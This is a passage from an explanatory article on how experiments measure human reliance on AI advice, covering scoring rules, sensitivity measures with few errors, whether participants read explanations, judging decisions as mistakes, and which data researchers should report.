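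One remedy is to ask participants for a probability and pay them according to a proper scoring rule, under which they can expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and a participant believes that the model has a 70% chance of being right. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, it rises to 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute error instead, claiming certainty would lower her expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30, so she would gain by exaggerating. Once researchers have honest probabilities, they can calculate what the participant should do under any payoffs.

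### Too few errors to measure

Knowledge of *z* is hard to measure when a test has few model errors, even if it has many cases. Ivo caught five of the 20 errors he saw. If he had caught six, his *d*′ would have risen from 0.61 to 0.76, higher than Hana's. With a model that is right 87% of the time, someone who judges 20 hotel reviews sees fewer than three errors on average.

Small counts can also make *d*′ infinite, which happens when someone never overrides a right answer and *F* is therefore zero. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts (wrong answers overridden and accepted, right answers overridden and accepted). If a model is right 80% of the time, and a person catches a quarter of its errors and never overrides a right answer, this fix gives her a *d*′ of about 1.9 over 100 cases but 1.4 over 20. Studies of different lengths could therefore report different sensitivities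 for people who behave identically.

Researchers should state how many errors each person saw and which correction they used. Their margins of error should account for differences among people and among cases, as Hase and Bansal's did.

### Whether people read the explanations

An explanation may have no effect because participants didn't read it, but researchers often conclude that it didn't help people understand the model. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (August 2025) is one of the few experiments that checked whether participants read the explanations. Its 283 participants each made predictions about 15 students, before and after seeing suggestions from an AI that was right about 11 of them. Most also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighting, a bar chart or text.

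In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation, asking participants to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this check. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The researchers first suspected that participants had not taken the task seriously, but the results didn't support this. Final choices were correct 75.1% of the time when participants took less than two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who saw it. Participants generally spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them, so they may have skipped the explanation because they saw no need for it. The researchers concluded that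 their test was a poor measure of effort, though it showed that most people don't read every explanation closely.

This complicates comparisons between explanations. The text and highlighted explanations contained the same information, but people spent longer with the text. When the AI disagreed with them, the odds that they would switch to its suggestion were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation (95% confidence interval 2 to 22), while highlighting had no clear effect. The text persuaded people with no experience of AI but barely helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They switched to right suggestions 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time.

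Researchers could record how long people look at explanations and report this separately for agreements and disagreements. They could also ask a question that only the explanation answers, though people might then read the next explanation more carefully. The dropout study suggests eye tracking, but raises the same concern that measuring people's behaviour may change it.

### When a choice counts as a mistake

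Many researchers conclude from scores that people make biased decisions or rely too much on AI. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can support such a conclusion only if it gives participants enough information to work out the best choice. Like Fok and Weld, they judge a choice by what the person could know at the time. For example, taking an umbrella on a day that turns out dry was a good decision if the forecast and the harm of getting wet justified it.

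To identify the best choice, a participant needs to know which answers could be true, which choices she can make and how researchers will score each choice. She also needs to know how the information on her screen relates to the true answer, including how common each answer is, unless the display already accounts for this.

In another of their examples, people decide whether to book flights using a model that predicts delays. They know that the model is right 80% of the time, and they see a percentage described as its confidence. People who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But the researchers did not tell participants how common delays are or exactly what "confidence" means.

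Suppose that when the model shows 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when it predicts that a flight will be on time and only 50% when it predicts a delay. Someone who assumes that 70% applies to both predictions will trust the delay warnings too much, and she has no way to find out that she is wrong. If she had complete information, researchers could investigate whether she made a bad choice because she started with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revised her beliefs incorrectly or chose badly given those beliefs.

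All 39 experiments that Hullman and colleagues examined drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of them (26%) gave participants enough information in at least some conditions, including seven that did so in every condition. Another four did not report enough detail to tell. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so the exact count depends partly on individual judgment. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, and later practice may differ.

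Researchers rarely compared participants' scores with the best attainable score, even when participants had enough information. This comparison can change the conclusion. If Ivo knew nothing about the cases except the model's answers, the best he could score was 80%, so his 77% was only three points below the best attainable score, although it was 23 points below 100%.

The best attainable score also matters when researchers combine many studies. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of, by their count, 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions on average. That average may combine tasks where explanations had nothing useful to add, as with the beer reviews, with tasks where people missed information that a better explanation could have pointed out.

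Hullman and colleagues respond to several objections:

- People are not perfectly rational. The researchers agree, and use the rational choice only as a standard against which to measure what people do.
- Real decisions don't come with scoring rules, so vague instructions may seem more realistic. They reply that participants will then guess what the researchers want, and their guesses may have little to do with their goals outside the laboratory.
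- People bring their own knowledge to a task. The researchers suggest including people's unaided answers in the benchmark, as in the 2024 re-analysis of the hotel reviews.

They also accept that an experiment without a fully specified decision can show cause and effect. If people randomly assigned to receive advice are more accurate, the advice caused the improvement. But the experiment can't show that people without advice decided badly given what they knew.

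The argument is weaker against direct tests of *g*. A student who mispredicts a classifier's output doesn't know that output, regardless of the instructions. Giving people complete information could also defeat the purpose of some experiments. If the researchers had told the factory-game players which objects Marvin got wrong, the players would have had nothing to learn. A fair standard in such a game is what an ideal player could have learned from the feedback so far, which is why Hullman and colleagues ask researchers to account for learning.

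### What others need to recompute a score

When a question has two possible answers and people answer it before and after seeing the AI's advice, eight counts are enough to calculate most measures of reliance, including accuracy, agreement, overreliance, underreliance, both relative reliance ratios and *d*′. There is one count for each combination of three facts about a response: whether the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right.

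*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance from cases where a person already agreed with the AI, because the person might have given the same answer without advice. If one study counts these cases as accepted advice and another leaves them out, the studies' acceptance rates will differ even if people behaved identically.

Raees and Papangelis call for researchers to agree on common measures. This would help future studies, but sharing the counts would let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. With more than two answers, eight counts are no longer enough, since a person can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. It is simpler to publish one row of data for every response, along with some facts about the study:

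| What to report | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| For each response: participant, case, position in the sequence, true answer, model's answer, and every answer the participant gave | Recalculate the measures, separate early trials from late ones, and allow for repeated answers by the same people |
| Confidence ratings and time spent on the explanation, if collected | Calculate AUC and check whether people read the explanations |
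| Number of possible answers | Work out the score from guessing |
| How researchers chose the cases, and the model's accuracy on them and in normal use | Adjust the results to a different mix of cases |
| Full instructions, feedback and payment rule | Judge whether people could have identified the best choice |
| Number of people excluded, the reason, and their data | Repeat the analysis with everyone included |
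| Best attainable score and how researchers calculated it | See how much room there was for improvement |

The instructions should include any accuracy figure that participants received. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants the model's accuracy on a larger dataset, which differed from its accuracy on the cases participants saw. A participant who noticed the difference would have had good reason to ignore the stated figure. Seven of the 39 studies also didn't report enough to show whether they paid a flat fee.

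With detailed data, other researchers can apply the same calculations to different experiments. Berger and colleagues did this with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, from experiments on topics as different as skin cancer and fake videos. But nobody can recover an answer that the original researchers never asked for, such as what Lai and Tan's participants would have said before they saw a prediction.
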